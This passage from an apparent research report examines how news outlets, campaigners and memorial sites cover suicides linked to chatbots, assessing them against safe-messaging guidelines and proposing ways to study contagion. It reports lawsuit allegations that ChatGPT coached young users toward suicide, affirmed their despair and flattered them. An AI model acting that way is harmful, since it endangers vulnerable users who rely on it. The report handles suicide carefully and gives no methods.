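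Indian newspapers may have been more careful than usual about methods when they covered the Blue Whale game. *Progress towards prevention of suicide in India by improving print media reporting* found that newspapers in the state of Tamil Nadu gave the method in 93% of ordinary suicide stories in 2016 and 87% in 2023. Only 32% of the Blue Whale articles did. Many of those were general warnings to parents that mentioned a death or two in passing, so there was less reason to describe a method. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that a technology angle makes reporters more reckless about the method.

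The writers were reckless in assigning causes. In 81% of the articles, they typically wrote "allegedly" or "supposedly" once and then described the death as though the game had certainly caused it. One article reported that nobody had found any trace of the game on a boy's phone or laptop, but still discussed his death only in connection with it. About half the articles offered reasons why young people took part, usually without an interview with them or their families. Only 8% of the stated reasons involved depression or earlier suicidal thoughts.

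Reporters covering chatbot-linked deaths have much better evidence than those who covered the Blue Whale game. Nobody could confirm how many deaths, if any, the game had contributed to, whereas a chat log can show that a particular person used a particular product and what it replied. It would be wrong to dismiss the chatbot cases as the same sort of panic. But the warning about "allegedly" still applies, because the word is also common in chatbot coverage and a story can use it at the top while presenting the claim as certain everywhere else.

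Roth and colleagues also noticed that journalists often explained how people joined the game and what its stages were, which a vulnerable reader could use as instructions. Ordinary guidelines don't mention this problem. News stories that explain how someone got a chatbot to ignore its safeguards carry a similar risk, and nobody has counted those either.

### Six headlines and two stories

The table below compares the main headlines of six news reports with the parts of the guidelines that apply to headlines. The reports are a convenience sample from six outlets, all cited earlier for facts about the lawsuits. Three of the outlets write mainly for lawyers or government specialists, so the headlines are probably calmer than average. Six headlines are also too few to estimate how often coverage follows the guidelines.

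| Outlet | Leaves out the word "suicide" | Leaves out method and place of death | Does not state as fact that a chatbot caused a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Government, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Axios, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Daily Journal, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Law360, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Associated Press, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Focal News, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |

All six editors avoided the more serious faults. Law360 wrote that a suit was "claiming" ChatGPT had aided a suicide, and the Associated Press attributed the claim of harm to children to the states, each with a single verb. The three headlines with the word "suicide" break the international rule but not the American one. Leaving the word out can hide the deaths, though. Axios referred to suits over "safety, mental health", and a reader who saw only that would not know that anyone had died.

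Good practice is also possible in the body of a story. On 2 September 2025, DRG News (2025), a local American outlet, reported how OpenAI and Meta were changing their chatbots' responses to teenagers in distress. The report gave the 988 number just before it mentioned Adam Raine's death, so readers would see the number before the part most likely to upset them. It presented the claim that ChatGPT had coached him as an allegation in his parents' lawsuit. Because the report was about the companies' changes, the reporter needed only a sentence or so to explain his death.

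PolitiFact's article on the lawsuits was one of very few among the 71 to set out the company's case that other factors were involved. It also quoted a psychotherapist on the risks to minors and used the recommended phrase "died by suicide". But its account of another death, of a 23-year-old student, goes from recipes and coursework to declarations of love between him and the chatbot, and then straight to his suicide. The article attributes this history to court documents and his family and says the lawsuit is pending, but the order of the sentences still suggests a cause that no court has established. A love story that ends in death is also close to the romantic treatment that guidelines warn against. A sentence about what else was happening in his life, if the reporter could find out, would have made the account less neat and probably more accurate.

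*Newspaper Adherence to Media Reporting Guidelines* compared how ten large American newspapers covered the suicides of the designer Kate Spade and the chef Anthony Bourdain, who died three days apart in June 2018. None of the ten reached the researchers' threshold for following the guidelines closely, and they rarely or never followed six of the 14 guidelines. But they did better on Bourdain than on Spade, possibly because their coverage of Spade had drawn heavy criticism in the days between the two deaths.

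## Do campaigns, adverts and memorial websites communicate safely?

Campaigns about chatbot-linked deaths only partly follow safe messaging advice. The posters and written statements discussed below leave out suicide methods, which is the most important precaution. But several treat a chatbot as the sole cause of a death, and some don't tell readers in distress where to find help.

Unlike journalists, campaigners can publish without an editor, and no press code covers their memorial websites or social media posts. They also rely on repetition, and may show the same child's photograph at every hearing and anniversary until the law changes, whereas newspapers usually drop a story after a few days. *Media Exposure of Suicidal Behaviour*, a 2023 overview of six systematic reviews, recommends against repeated reports of the same suicide, and repetition was one of the few features still linked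 to harm in the Austrian newspaper comparison.

Campaigners can't control what appears with their post once other people share it. Thorn, McKay and colleagues (2023) warn in *#chatsafe* that others may screenshot or alter a post. They suggest giving a helpline in the post, the caption or the comments, but only a number inside the image is sure to appear in a screenshot.

### What safe messaging guides ask of campaigners

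Samaritans' *Suicide prevention communications guide*, dated March 2025, has the most relevant advice because it covers campaigns for one particular change. Samaritans asks these campaigns to present the problem they want to fix as a risk factor and to mention the wider circumstances. A campaign against a chatbot company could say that the product may have put a vulnerable teenager in more danger, and explain what the company should change, without saying that the product killed him.

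Samaritans also asks campaigners to think about everyone who might see their material, including people affected by the problem it highlights. A poster meant for parents or legislators will also reach suicidal teenagers. Campaigns should offer hope, list sources of help, and avoid disproportionate stunts and props. They should take particular care with photographs of people who have died, because viewers identify more readily with someone they can see. Memorials and anniversaries need the same care because they can glamorise a death.

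According to the same guide, stories about a person's life rather than their suicide don't appear to cause a Werther effect. The US recommendations for journalists advise more caution about vivid personal details. This disagreement matters less for chatbot campaigns than for obituaries, since a campaign about a chatbot's part in a death can hardly avoid discussing the death.

Mindframe's *Communication professionals working in suicide prevention*, an Australian guide for organisations that deal with the media, focuses more on the people who speak. It advises caution about putting forward recently bereaved people. Before an interview, the organisation should check how the person is feeling and encourage them to tell the journalist which subjects are off limits. It should also ask to see the story before publication and follow up with the person afterwards. Mindframe warns against sensational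 language meant to draw attention, which is a hard rule for campaigners to follow because they need attention to succeed.

Thorn and colleagues wrote *#chatsafe* for people aged 12 to 25 who post about suicide or self-harm. *#chatsafe* advises anyone posting about a person who has died to have the family's permission, share only what they know to be true, and leave out how, when, where and with whom the death happened. It also advises against attributing the death to one event, even to make sense of it, because making sense of it may be better done in private. The guide objects specifically to theories "without any evidence", which leaves some room for a parent who has read months of chat logs to suggest a cause.

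The advice on other people's posts is not to share unsafe ones. Before posting, people should also decide whether they can monitor the comments, and turn them off if they can't. Influencers who are not mental health professionals should say so, and all influencers should remember that younger followers may be more impressionable. They should also link to an international directory of helplines and plan how to answer followers who write to them in crisis. Influencers who retell a chatbot-linked death to a large audience may need this advice more than the family does.

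Thorn and colleagues chose most of these recommendations by asking a panel of young people and a panel of experts to vote on them until they agreed. Their agreement is a reasonable basis for advice, but it doesn't show that following the advice prevents suicides.

### A website that counts deaths

The website LLMDeathCount keeps a running total of deaths linked to chatbots. Its maker announced it on the forums Lemmy and Hacker News in late 2025. In the Lemmy post, *LLMDeathCount.com*, brianpeiris wrote that the site was there to remember the people affected and to call out the dangers of AI and the corporations responsible, and that large language models "have led people to their deaths". The announcement mentioned no other factors in the deaths and no source of help.

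The site's direct audience seems to have been modest. The Lemmy post received 314 votes and 67 comments, and the Hacker News post received 56 points. But reporters also use the site's death count. In March 2026, *LLM deaths reach 23 after man dies* (2026), an article reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, gave the site's figure of 23 deaths since March 2023, 16 of them attributed to ChatGPT. It described all 23 as "caused by" language models.

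The total can't support that claim. It includes people aged 13 to 83, and the oldest is presumably the woman whose son killed her before his own suicide, so it mixes suicides with at least one killing. It also includes only deaths that reporters have heard about. Many thousands of ChatGPT users would probably die by suicide each year even if the product had no effect on them, and a list of 23 deaths can't show whether ChatGPT has raised or lowered that number.

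Some of the site's critics made the opposite mistake. In the Hacker News thread, which the site frontpage has copied, one commenter argued that about 30 reported deaths among 500 million users was nothing to worry about. But that count includes only deaths that a family, lawyer or journalist has connected with a chatbot, so it can't show whether the risk is small or large.

Another commenter, who claimed to have built and managed several suicide hotlines, gave a more useful criticism. This person wrote that it is natural to look for a reason why someone died, but that the answer is often "reductionist". The site's maker did not reply to this comment in the thread. Commenters mostly argued about whether the companies or the users were to blame, and hardly any discussed whether the site might affect vulnerable readers.

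The thread also shows why Samaritans, like Thorn and colleagues, want campaigners to plan for comments. One person wrote that anyone a chatbot could lead to suicide shouldn't have had a phone. A bereaved parent might easily have read that. Another person disclosed several suicide attempts as a teenager. Campaigners can moderate their own page but not a discussion of that page on someone else's forum.

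A memorial could do more for the people it lists by describing their lives. A running total records them only as deaths and changes only when someone else dies. Adding a crisis line and separating suicides from killings would be easy improvements to any such list.

Similar comparisons also spread through social media and news coverage. Futurism's *Quadruple It* reported on a post on the social network Bluesky by Ryan Marino, a physician, who pointed out that ChatGPT was linked to four times as many known deaths as Charged Lemonade, a drink sold by the American restaurant chain Panera. The comparison is an effective way to ask why regulators treat the two products differently, but it is useless as a measure of risk because it ignores how many people used each product and how the deaths were linked to them.

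### The mock OpenAI posters

In May 2026 the artist Darren Cullen put fake OpenAI adverts inside London Underground trains, copying the company's plain black-and-white style and using the ChatGPT logo. International Business Times UK's *Yes, We Built a Machine That Tells Teenagers to Kill Themselves* takes its title from the first line of the poster, which adds that the machine might also help with homework. Dupré (2026), in *Fake OpenAI Ads Appear on Subway*, reports that Cullen's website describes the posters as a warning about using ChatGPT in schools. He published his photographs of them on 21 May, at the end of a London education conference that OpenAI had attended.

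Nobody has said how many posters there were. Transport for London called them unauthorised and promised to remove them, but Cullen offered the files free to anyone who wanted to print more. News sites in Britain and the United States then showed the posters to far more people than the passengers in a few carriages.

The posters leave out methods, places and the names of the dead, but they do badly on most other points. Their joke depends on presenting ChatGPT as routinely telling teenagers to kill themselves, when OpenAI says that even in the Raine case ChatGPT directed the boy to help more than 100 times. Train passengers haven't chosen to look at the adverts and can't easily avoid them. The poster's only offer of further information is a QR code. A teenager in crisis who scanned it would reach Wikipedia's list of deaths linked to chatbots, according to International Business Times UK. Cullen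 could have linked to a page with a crisis line above the list without weakening the satire.

In its published objection, Transport for London said that Cullen had no permission for the posters, but did not raise the possibility that they might harm someone. Cullen had not answered Dupré's request for comment when Dupré's article appeared.

The news reports about the posters were arguably more dangerous than the posters. Both outlets repeated the slogan in their headlines and added details about a suicide method from one boy's chat log that were not on the poster. Campaigners can't control what reporters add, but they can include the reporting guidelines with any press release they send, as Samaritans recommends.

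### Actors speaking as chatbots

In December 2025 President Trump said he would sign an order to stop states from regulating AI. The American child-safety groups Heat Initiative, ParentsTogether Action and Design It For Us responded with a video advert narrated by the actress Juliette Lewis. Creative Collaboration's *Creepy chatbot PSA calls for AI regulation* (2025), reposted from the news site Mashable, describes the advert's unsettling actors, who play real chatbots that allegedly gave young users dangerous information. Three of the examples refer to cases in which ChatGPT allegedly coached young people into attempting suicide.

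The groups wanted to show legislators and voters what could happen if the states lost their power to act. Megan Garcia, whose son's death led to the first American lawsuit, said she feared that "many more families will endure the agony of losing a child". The groups' demand is specific and suggests that these deaths are preventable, which is close to what safe messaging guides recommend.

The format is riskier than the message because an actor who repeats a harmful reply to the camera is saying to each viewer what the chatbot allegedly said to a child, and some viewers will be suicidal. Making the actors creepy may help by making the advice repellent. But this only makes the chatbot frightening, and viewers can still identify with the child.

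The Mashable article ended with a long list of helplines. People who come across the advert on social media will see those helplines only if the groups put them in the video or the person sharing it adds them.

### What the parents' groups say

Bereaved parents run some of the campaigns and are the public face of many others. Parents who blame social media for their children's deaths had been lobbying Congress for several years before chatbots became a concern. Megan Garcia told her story to some of them on a video call in about 2024, according to The Star, and parents who blame chatbots now campaign with those who blame social media.

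Campaigners' written statements are fairly restrained. In October 2025 ParentsSOS, a group of parents whose children died after what they call preventable online harms, wrote to Sam Altman because OpenAI's lawyers had asked the Raines for information about their son's funeral, including who attended. *Survivor Parents Skewer OpenAI CEO for Harassing Family of Dead Teen* (2025), Fairplay's accompanying press release, quotes the letter as calling the request "heartless". The release doesn't mention the suicide method or describe the boy's last days. However, it says twice that ChatGPT "allegedly" drove him to suicide, which presents a single cause even with the qualifier. Its text also gives no helpline, which would have been sensible to include because reporters often copy from press releases.

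In another letter, parents asked senators to support the GUARD Act, a bill that would ban chatbots from interacting with anyone under 18 and require them to disclose that they are not human. They asked the senators to think of families like theirs and argued that other proposals put most of the burden on parents and children. Movieguide's *Parents Want Justice After AI Chatbots Pushed Children to Suicide* quoted the letter under a headline that states the cause as a fact, which the parents couldn't have prevented by wording their letter carefully.

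Campaigners sometimes repeat the unqualified claim that a chatbot caused a death. The Heat is On, a podcast that describes itself as a movement of parents, lists an item with Megan Garcia titled "An AI chatbot killed my son" among the resources for one episode. It would be unreasonable to ask Garcia to qualify her belief about why her son died, but the podcast's producers could have introduced the item in more careful words of their own.

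Deciding whether to use photographs is harder. At a Senate hearing on social media in 2024, more than a dozen parents held up pictures of their dead children, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stood up under pressure and apologised to the parents. The pictures worked because everyone in the room could see that these had been particular children. For the same reason, such pictures make it easier for other young people to identify with the children who died.

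Parents have also protested without giving details of anyone's death. On 1 December 2025 a group of them projected "Don't Let AI Buy the Government" onto a museum in Washington. Heat Initiative (2025), in a photo caption, lists itself among the organisers and identifies six of the bereaved parents who took part. Reporters covered the protest even though its message was about legislation.

The Jed Foundation, an American charity that works to prevent suicide among young people, shows that even an angry campaign can be careful. Its *When AI Hurts the Youth It Claims to Help* demands that developers enforce age limits and stop designing chatbots to be emotionally manipulative, and asks policymakers to bring chatbots under child-safety laws. Its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* describes in general terms the harms chatbots have done. Both make serious accusations against the companies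 without specifying a suicide method.

### Why the parents speak publicly

Parents have good reasons to talk about their children's deaths. In a survey in autumn 2025, 64% of American teenagers said they used chatbots. Many of their parents presumably thought of chatbots as homework help, which is how the Raines' son first used ChatGPT. A mother's account of what happened in her own home is more likely than a general warning to make another parent look at a child's phone.

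The parents also face opponents with far more money. The Star reports that AI companies and their executives have given hundreds of millions of dollars to political committees supporting candidates who favour the industry. The Kids Online Safety Act, which many of the parents campaigned for, passed the Senate by a large majority but failed in the House. When parents went to Washington in December 2025, some lawmakers refused to meet them. Politicians and journalists listen to the parents mainly because of their children's stories.

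The Raines used their story to make a specific demand. According to *LLMs and mental health* (Garcia, Chua and Brah, 2025), they wanted OpenAI and Altman to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o immediately. Find Way's *Parents of deceased teen Adam Raine urge Senate to act* (2025), another repost from Mashable, covers their testimony to senators that September. They told the committee that on the day Adam died, Altman had argued in a public talk for releasing AI systems to get feedback while the stakes were relatively low. Their question to him, "low stakes for who?", made a point that a general statement about the dangers of AI could not have made.

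The hearing was about five months after their son's death, so Mindframe's caution about recent bereavement applies. But Congress doesn't schedule hearings around families' readiness, and Mindframe recommends speaking carefully rather than staying silent. The people around the parents can help by agreeing with them beforehand what to leave out, and by staying in touch after the media attention ends.

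The evidence of contagion from private people's deaths is too weak to justify asking parents to keep quiet, although the research on teenage suicide clusters is a reason for care. Families would definitely lose their influence by staying silent, and the benefit is uncertain. They lose very little by leaving out the method. The organisations that publish their stories should do most of the remaining work, such as adding a helpline and mentioning other circumstances, because they have the staff for it.

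Some parents want to protect young people who may have seen harmful material. *Public and mental health professionals' perspectives on social media and suicide exposure*, a 2025 interview study, includes an account of a parent whose child died by a method that had gained attention on TikTok. The parent used TikTok to give helpful information to the same audience. Nobody measured the effect, but the approach makes sense because the people who saw the dangerous videos were unlikely to read a newspaper article about them.

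### Do awareness campaigns help people at risk?

Suicide awareness campaigns often improve what people know and say about suicide, but it is unclear whether they reduce deaths. *Australian R U OK?Day campaign*, a 2019 paper, summarises earlier reviews that found better knowledge, better attitudes and more calls to helplines. Suicides also fell after some campaigns, but nobody has confirmed that the campaigns were the cause.

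A local campaign in the London borough of Barnet had one of the more promising results. *Can a local low-budget intervention make a difference to suicide rates?* (2025) reports a sizeable drop in suicides during and after the campaign, compared with other areas. The researchers then repeated the analysis as if the campaign had taken place at various later dates. An effect also appeared in one in eight of these tests, more than the usual limit of one in 20, so they have only moderate confidence that the campaign caused the drop.

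*Analysis of the impact of the Brazilian Suicide Prevention Campaign "Yellow September"* (2024) found no statistically significant fall in suicides after the national campaign began in 2015. It cites another study in which suicide rates rose afterwards, especially in the second half of the year. The rise is a warning sign, but it is weak evidence that the campaign caused harm, because suicides in Brazil were already increasing and the campaign ran everywhere at once, leaving no region without it for comparison.

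Campaigns can reach people outside their intended audience. *Crafting safe and effective suicide prevention media messages* (2018) describes an Australian workshop where experts worried that messages intended to reduce stigma might make suicide seem normal or have unexpected effects on other groups.

Experiments on billboards suggest that small differences in wording matter. In *Suicide Prevention Public Service Announcements Impact Help-Seeking Attitudes*, Klimes-Dougan, Wright and Klingbeil (2016) randomly assigned 785 American university students to see either a 30-second television advert or one of two billboards for five seconds. The billboards differed only in their main message, which was either "Prevent suicide. Treat depression" or "Stop depression from taking another life."

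Afterwards the students rated, from 0 to 4, how likely they were to help a suicidal friend in various ways, such as telling an adult. The average was 2.64 for the first billboard, 2.81 for the second and 2.83 for the television advert. The gap between the billboards is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small but notable for five seconds of reading. Of those who saw the first billboard, 36% had a history of depression or a suicide attempt, compared with 27% for the second, but the researchers adjusted for this. They did not measure whether anyone later sought help.

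Earlier experiments by the same group were less encouraging. College students who saw the first billboard were less likely to support seeking help than students who saw no message, and a study in high schools raised concerns about its effect on students already at high risk. That billboard was designed by a suicide prevention charity and told people to see a doctor. The students saw it for five seconds, whereas a passenger might sit opposite Cullen's poster for several minutes. His message is also much more disturbing and doesn't suggest talking to anyone.

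## Has publicity about chatbot-linked deaths caused imitation?

No published study or official statement appears to connect a later suicide or attempt to news about a chatbot-linked death. Coroners' files might record such a connection, but nobody seems to have searched them for one. Imitation is still plausible, especially among teenagers, and could cause a significant number of deaths without noticeably changing national statistics.

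### The closest thing to direct evidence

Stephanie Gray's 40-year-old son died in November 2025, a little over two months after the Raines filed their suit, and she sued OpenAI in 2026. Courthouse News' *Mother says ChatGPT used son's favorite book to encourage his suicide* reports her claim that her son knew about Adam Raine's suicide and was worried that ChatGPT was manipulating him. OpenAI called his death a "very tragic situation" and said it was reviewing the filings, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*.

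If Gray is right, her son had heard of the earlier case, but that doesn't mean he imitated it. The news may even have made him warier of the product, as campaigners would hope, though not enough to prevent his death. Lawsuits are also a poor source of evidence about imitation, because a parent who alleged that press coverage had contributed to a death would give OpenAI another cause to blame.

Coverage of the lawsuit over Adam Raine's suicide can hardly have influenced the four suicides over which families sued on 6 November 2025. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026), a paper on how ChatGPT affirms its users, lists all five people. They died between April and August, and the Raines sued on 26 August. Readers who go by the order of the lawsuits could mistakenly think that each death followed news of the last.

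Gray's son and Charbel Habib's son died after the publicity began. But so many people use ChatGPT that some of them would die by suicide in any month, regardless of news coverage.

### Who has warned about imitation?

Warnings that publicity could cause imitation seem to have come mainly from commentators, not suicide researchers. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a policy briefing by the charity Samaritans, does not discuss this risk.

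Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* criticises an episode of John Oliver's satirical news programme *Last Week Tonight* for dwelling on suicide methods, presenting chatbots as the cause of several deaths and using stigmatising language, despite existing guidance on preventing contagion. The article gives no example of a viewer who came to harm, and it argues against making the companies more liable. The evidence supports its objection to dwelling on methods much better than its objection to presenting chatbots as the cause.

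A commenter on Techdirt's earlier article, *Before We Blame AI For Suicide*, made a different argument. The commenter, who had lost a school friend to suicide, worried that blaming others gives someone with suicidal thoughts another reason to act on them. Although revenge on a software company seems an unlikely motive, a story in which a death leads to a Senate hearing could make the death seem to have achieved something. Samaritans' *Guidance for reporting suicides involving novel methods* tells journalists to leave out comments that present suicide as a "solution", presumably for similar reasons.

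### The argument by analogy

Without direct evidence, people who fear imitation have to argue from coverage of other suicides. Heavy reporting of some suicides, mostly those of celebrities, has probably caused further suicides. The size of the increase depends partly on the amount of coverage, whether it describes the method, and whether readers resemble the person who died. Stories about chatbot-linked deaths share some of these features, so they may also cause suicides, but they differ from celebrity coverage in ways that could make the effect much smaller.

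Youth is one reason for concern. Stanford Medicine describes contagion as most common among teenagers and young adults. Minors were the subject of 21 of the 71 articles that Chung and colleagues collected, a far higher proportion than their share of suicides. The person was male in 51 of the articles. Most people who die by suicide are also male, so many of the readers at highest risk will be the same sex as the person in the story.

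The portraits are often sympathetic, and some come from lawyers. When the Raines sued, the press release from the Tech Justice Law Project (2025) described Adam's sport, his reading and the career he was considering. Reporters have since written long profiles of other people. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) is a nearly 3,000-word article about the death of a 29-year-old woman. 404 Media's *Tell Everyone*, about Gray's son, prints a crisis line above the text but opens with the contents of a letter he left, which the guidelines advise against. Such details make it easier for a reader in similar trouble to identify with the person who died.

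The effect of repetition is harder to judge. *Public and mental health professionals' perspectives on social media and suicide exposure* states that imitation becomes more likely as coverage gets more repetitive or reaches more people. News about a celebrity's death usually fades within weeks, but a lawsuit produces new stories at every filing, hearing and ruling. Chung and colleagues suggest that litigation keeps certain cases visible because it gives journalists a ready-made narrative, identifiable people and documents. Nobody knows whether coverage spread over a year does more harm than the same amount in one week.

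About half of the articles relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, and many quote the conversations. Samaritans advises against reporting notes or social media comments because they can romanticise suicide. Unlike a note, a chat log can also contain replies that agree with the writer's despair. Since the chatbot addresses its user as "you", a reader in the same state of mind could feel that the reply is addressed to them. This fear is reasonable, but no experiment has tested it.

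The main reason to expect a smaller effect is that the people who died were not famous. Researchers have not established any national rise in suicides after coverage of private individuals. Some of the young people in the lawsuits became well known after they died, but readers had no attachment to them before then.

Most of the stories also blame a company. Chung and colleagues found that they often concentrated on corporate negligence and gaps in regulation, which romanticizes the death less than a story about doomed love. The Austrian finding that imitation was less likely after reports about suspected criminals is not reassuring here, because those reports put the person who died in a bad light, whereas a story about a negligent company makes the person look more innocent.

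An **emphasis on loss** could also help, because a parent's grief may remind readers that other people would miss them. The articles were mostly tragic or protective in tone. But there is better evidence for stories about people who survived a crisis. Dr Whiteside, interviewed in Psychiatric Times (2025), recommends real accounts of how people got through suicidal thoughts, because they can make readers feel less isolated. Chatbot coverage contains few such accounts, and only two of the 61 articles with a coded outcome were about a nonfatal suicide attempt.

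Fame should carry more weight than the other differences because it is the only one whose effect on suicide deaths researchers have tested repeatedly. Any effect on the national total is therefore likely to be much smaller than the effect found after celebrity suicides. The analogy is most worrying for an article that combines a close portrait of a teenager with unfamiliar information about a method.

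### Do the stories teach readers what a chatbot will discuss?

A distressed reader may learn from a news story that a chatbot will talk about suicide for hours, or what sort of request it has answered, and then try the same thing. Older coverage of suicide didn't carry this risk, and nobody has measured whether such imitation happens. The nearest precedent is the reporting of unfamiliar methods, which Samaritans links to wider use of those methods and to more deaths. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot is not a method and most readers have already heard of chatbots.

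News stories are unlikely to be the main way people learn that they can tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, because many people have already used chatbots for mental health support. Samaritans' briefing cites a survey by the charity Mental Health UK in which 37% of adults said they had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. OpenAI estimates that more than a million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent.

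Few readers would know how a particular user got a dangerous answer from a chatbot if news coverage didn't describe it. This information may go out of date as companies improve their safeguards. Techdirt cites a survey which found that many mainstream chatbots had become notably better at recognising suicidal intent and referring people to help. But news articles stay online for years, and some chatbots have weaker protections than others.

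If coverage does lead more distressed people to use chatbots, the effect depends on whether the chatbots help or harm them. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) calls the number of people who turn to chatbots both horrifying and a source of hope. Miers and Yeh's opinion article, *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, cites a study of people aged 12 to 21 in which 13% had used chatbots for mental health advice. More than 92% of those users called the advice helpful. In another study, of more than 1,000 users of the companion app Replika, 30 said it had helped them avoid suicide. These results are users' own judgements, and the surveys could not include anyone who had died after using a chatbot.

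News stories could also frighten people away from chatbots, including ones that were helping them. That might be a loss for someone who talks to nobody else, but it might be the best result publicity could have for someone whose chatbot was reinforcing their despair, as Gray alleges her son's was.

OpenAI could help answer the question. It already estimates how many conversations show signs of suicidal planning, so it could compare the daily numbers before and after a major story. A rise would not prove harm, because some of the additional users might be looking for help. The company would also have to check how well ChatGPT responded to these users.

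### How big would a rise have to be?

Youth suicides would have to rise by about 12% after one burst of coverage for researchers to have a good chance of detecting the increase in a single month's national figures. *Characterizing Online Activities Contributing to Suicide Mortality among Youth* (Ananthasubramaniam, Thulin and colleagues, 2025) gives a rate of 11.0 suicides per 100,000 Americans aged 10 to 24 in 2021. With roughly 65 million people in that age group, that is about 7,150 deaths a year, or 596 in an average month.

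The monthly number of deaths varies by chance. If the deaths are independent of one another, the standard deviation is the square root of the expected number, or about 24, and the count would be within 48 of the average in 95% of months (1.96 × 24.4). Researchers could call a month unusually high only if the count reached about 644, which is 8% above average.

But if the true rise were exactly 8%, the count would fall below that threshold about half the time. The true rise would have to be about 12%, or 70 additional deaths, to give an 80% chance of crossing it, which is the usual standard in planning a study. The table applies the same standard to other comparisons.

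| Comparison | Expected deaths, ages 10 to 24 | Smallest rise likely to be detected | Additional deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, chance variation only | 596 | 12% | 70 |
| One month, with a less certain forecast | 596 | 19% | 110 |
| Two weeks | 274 | 17% | 47 |
| Twelve separate two-week periods combined | 3,288 | 5% | 160 |

The 19% figure allows for uncertainty in the expected number of deaths. When Fink and colleagues forecast US suicides for the month Robin Williams died, their prediction interval was about 1.6 times as wide as chance alone would make it. The right figure for young people is probably between 12% and 19%, because chance accounts for more of the variation in a smaller group. The 2021 rate is out of date, but the 12% would barely change if there were 10% fewer deaths a month.

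A brief rise in suicides can also be hard to see in monthly figures. *Could Celebrity Suicides Be Contagious?*, a news report on a study of three celebrity deaths, says that the higher rates of contagion faded after about two weeks. If coverage of a teenager's death raised youth suicides by 13% for two weeks, matching the average effect for celebrity suicides, there would be about 36 additional deaths, or 6% of a month's total, which is too few to stand out.

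The real effect is probably smaller. According to Undark's *On the delicate topic of youth suicide journalists are faltering* (2022), between 1% and 5% of suicides among teenagers and young adults occur in clusters, probably through contagion. At the 2021 rate, that would be 6 to 30 deaths a month. Publicity about chatbots could therefore cause as many deaths as all known clusters combined, and the increase would not be detectable in any single month's data.

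A 1% rise in youth suicides that lasted a year would mean about 70 more deaths. To detect a rise that small, researchers would need a period of heavy coverage long enough to include about 78,000 expected youth suicides, which would take 11 years. A month with no visible rise after a major lawsuit is therefore very weak evidence that the coverage was harmless.

### Why growing chatbot use confuses the comparison

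If youth suicides were higher in the year after August 2025 than in the year before, the cause might be publicity, young people's growing use of chatbots, or an unrelated trend. If chatbots prevent more suicides than they cause, their growing use could instead lower the total and hide deaths from imitation.

Comparing months with more and less coverage would not show whether the coverage caused imitation. As more people use chatbots, more users will die by suicide, more families will sue, and reporters will write more stories. Coverage and suicides among users could then rise together even if nobody imitated the deaths in the news.

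The chatbots were changing at the same time. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, the month the Raines sued, although people could still choose the older model, according to Courthouse News. If the new model was safer, fewer deaths among users could have offset some deaths from imitation. Publicity also pushed companies to improve their safeguards, so simply comparing deaths before and after the coverage would mix any harm it caused with the benefit of those improvements.

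Comparisons over short periods avoid much of this because chatbot use changes little from one week to the next, while the number of articles about a death can go from none to hundreds in a day. But a two-week comparison would miss any slow effect of hearing such stories month after month.

### A study that could answer the question

Researchers can use the lawsuits as a natural experiment. Newspapers usually report a celebrity's death at once, so it is hard to separate the effect of the death from the effect of the coverage. But many chatbot-linked deaths become national news only when a family sues, months later. The Raines, for example, sued more than four months after their son died. Lawyers largely determine the filing date, without knowing how many suicides there will be that week.

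Researchers would first need a daily count of articles, broadcasts and widely shared posts about these deaths. They could start with the dated articles listed on a page of the OECD's AI incident monitor, *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth* (2025). They would also need to record whether each story gave a method, quoted a chat log or offered help. The automated system that Levi-Belz and Elyoseph tested could do some of this recording, since its scores agreed fairly well with those of human raters (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement).

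The team would use these counts to choose perhaps a dozen bursts of coverage and would publish the list before looking at any data on deaths. It would then forecast daily suicides by age and sex from the earlier pattern and compare the forecast with the actual numbers in the two weeks after each burst. With twelve bursts, the study could detect a rise of about 5% among people aged 10 to 24 if the forecasts were accurate.

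If publicity caused imitation, suicides should rise after bursts of coverage but not before them, and rise more when there was more coverage or when it described a method. The rise should also be greatest among people who resembled the person in the story. As a check, researchers could repeat the analysis on random dates and in countries where the lawsuits got little attention.

The study should also include calls, texts and chats to the 988 crisis line, by age if possible. These contacts far outnumber deaths, so a change would be easier to see. *Are Celebrity Suicides 'Contagious' Among Regular Folk?* describes the study of three celebrity deaths, which compared weekly calls with deaths and found about twice as many excess deaths after Williams's suicide as after the two in 2018. If contacts and deaths both rose after chatbot stories, contagion would be the most likely explanation, but if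 only contacts rose, the coverage might be prompting people to get help.

Records of individual deaths could fill some of the gaps left by national totals. Ananthasubramaniam and colleagues used a US registry of violent deaths, in which trained staff summarise the findings of police and coroners. About a third of the summaries for 29,124 young people who died by suicide between 2013 and 2022 contained a word that suggested online activity. Researchers could search newer summaries for mentions of chatbots and the names of publicised cases. They would miss many relevant deaths, because investigators record only what relatives tell them or what they find on a device. In 2020 the registry also still lacked data from California, Florida, Hawaii and New York.

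Such a study would take years, but it could begin long after the stories were published. Nieman Lab's *Stories of resilience may be linked to lower suicide rates* (2022) reports that Niederkrotenthaler first heard of the rapper Logic in 2020, three years after Logic released his song about a crisis line. Niederkrotenthaler's team could still measure what happened to calls and deaths.

An experiment could test much sooner what readers learn from the stories. Researchers could randomly assign adults to read a chatbot story with or without the quoted conversation, then ask about their mood and whom they would talk to if they had suicidal thoughts. As in the earlier trials of recovery stories, they would have to screen out people in immediate danger and offer support to everyone else, so the results would apply least to the readers at highest risk.

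## What has the public gained from coverage of these deaths?

Coverage of chatbot-linked deaths helped bring about a Senate hearing, an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, the US consumer protection agency), and probably some changes to the products. Lawsuits and other scandals about chatbots also contributed. Nobody has measured whether any of the changes has prevented a death.

### What changed, and why

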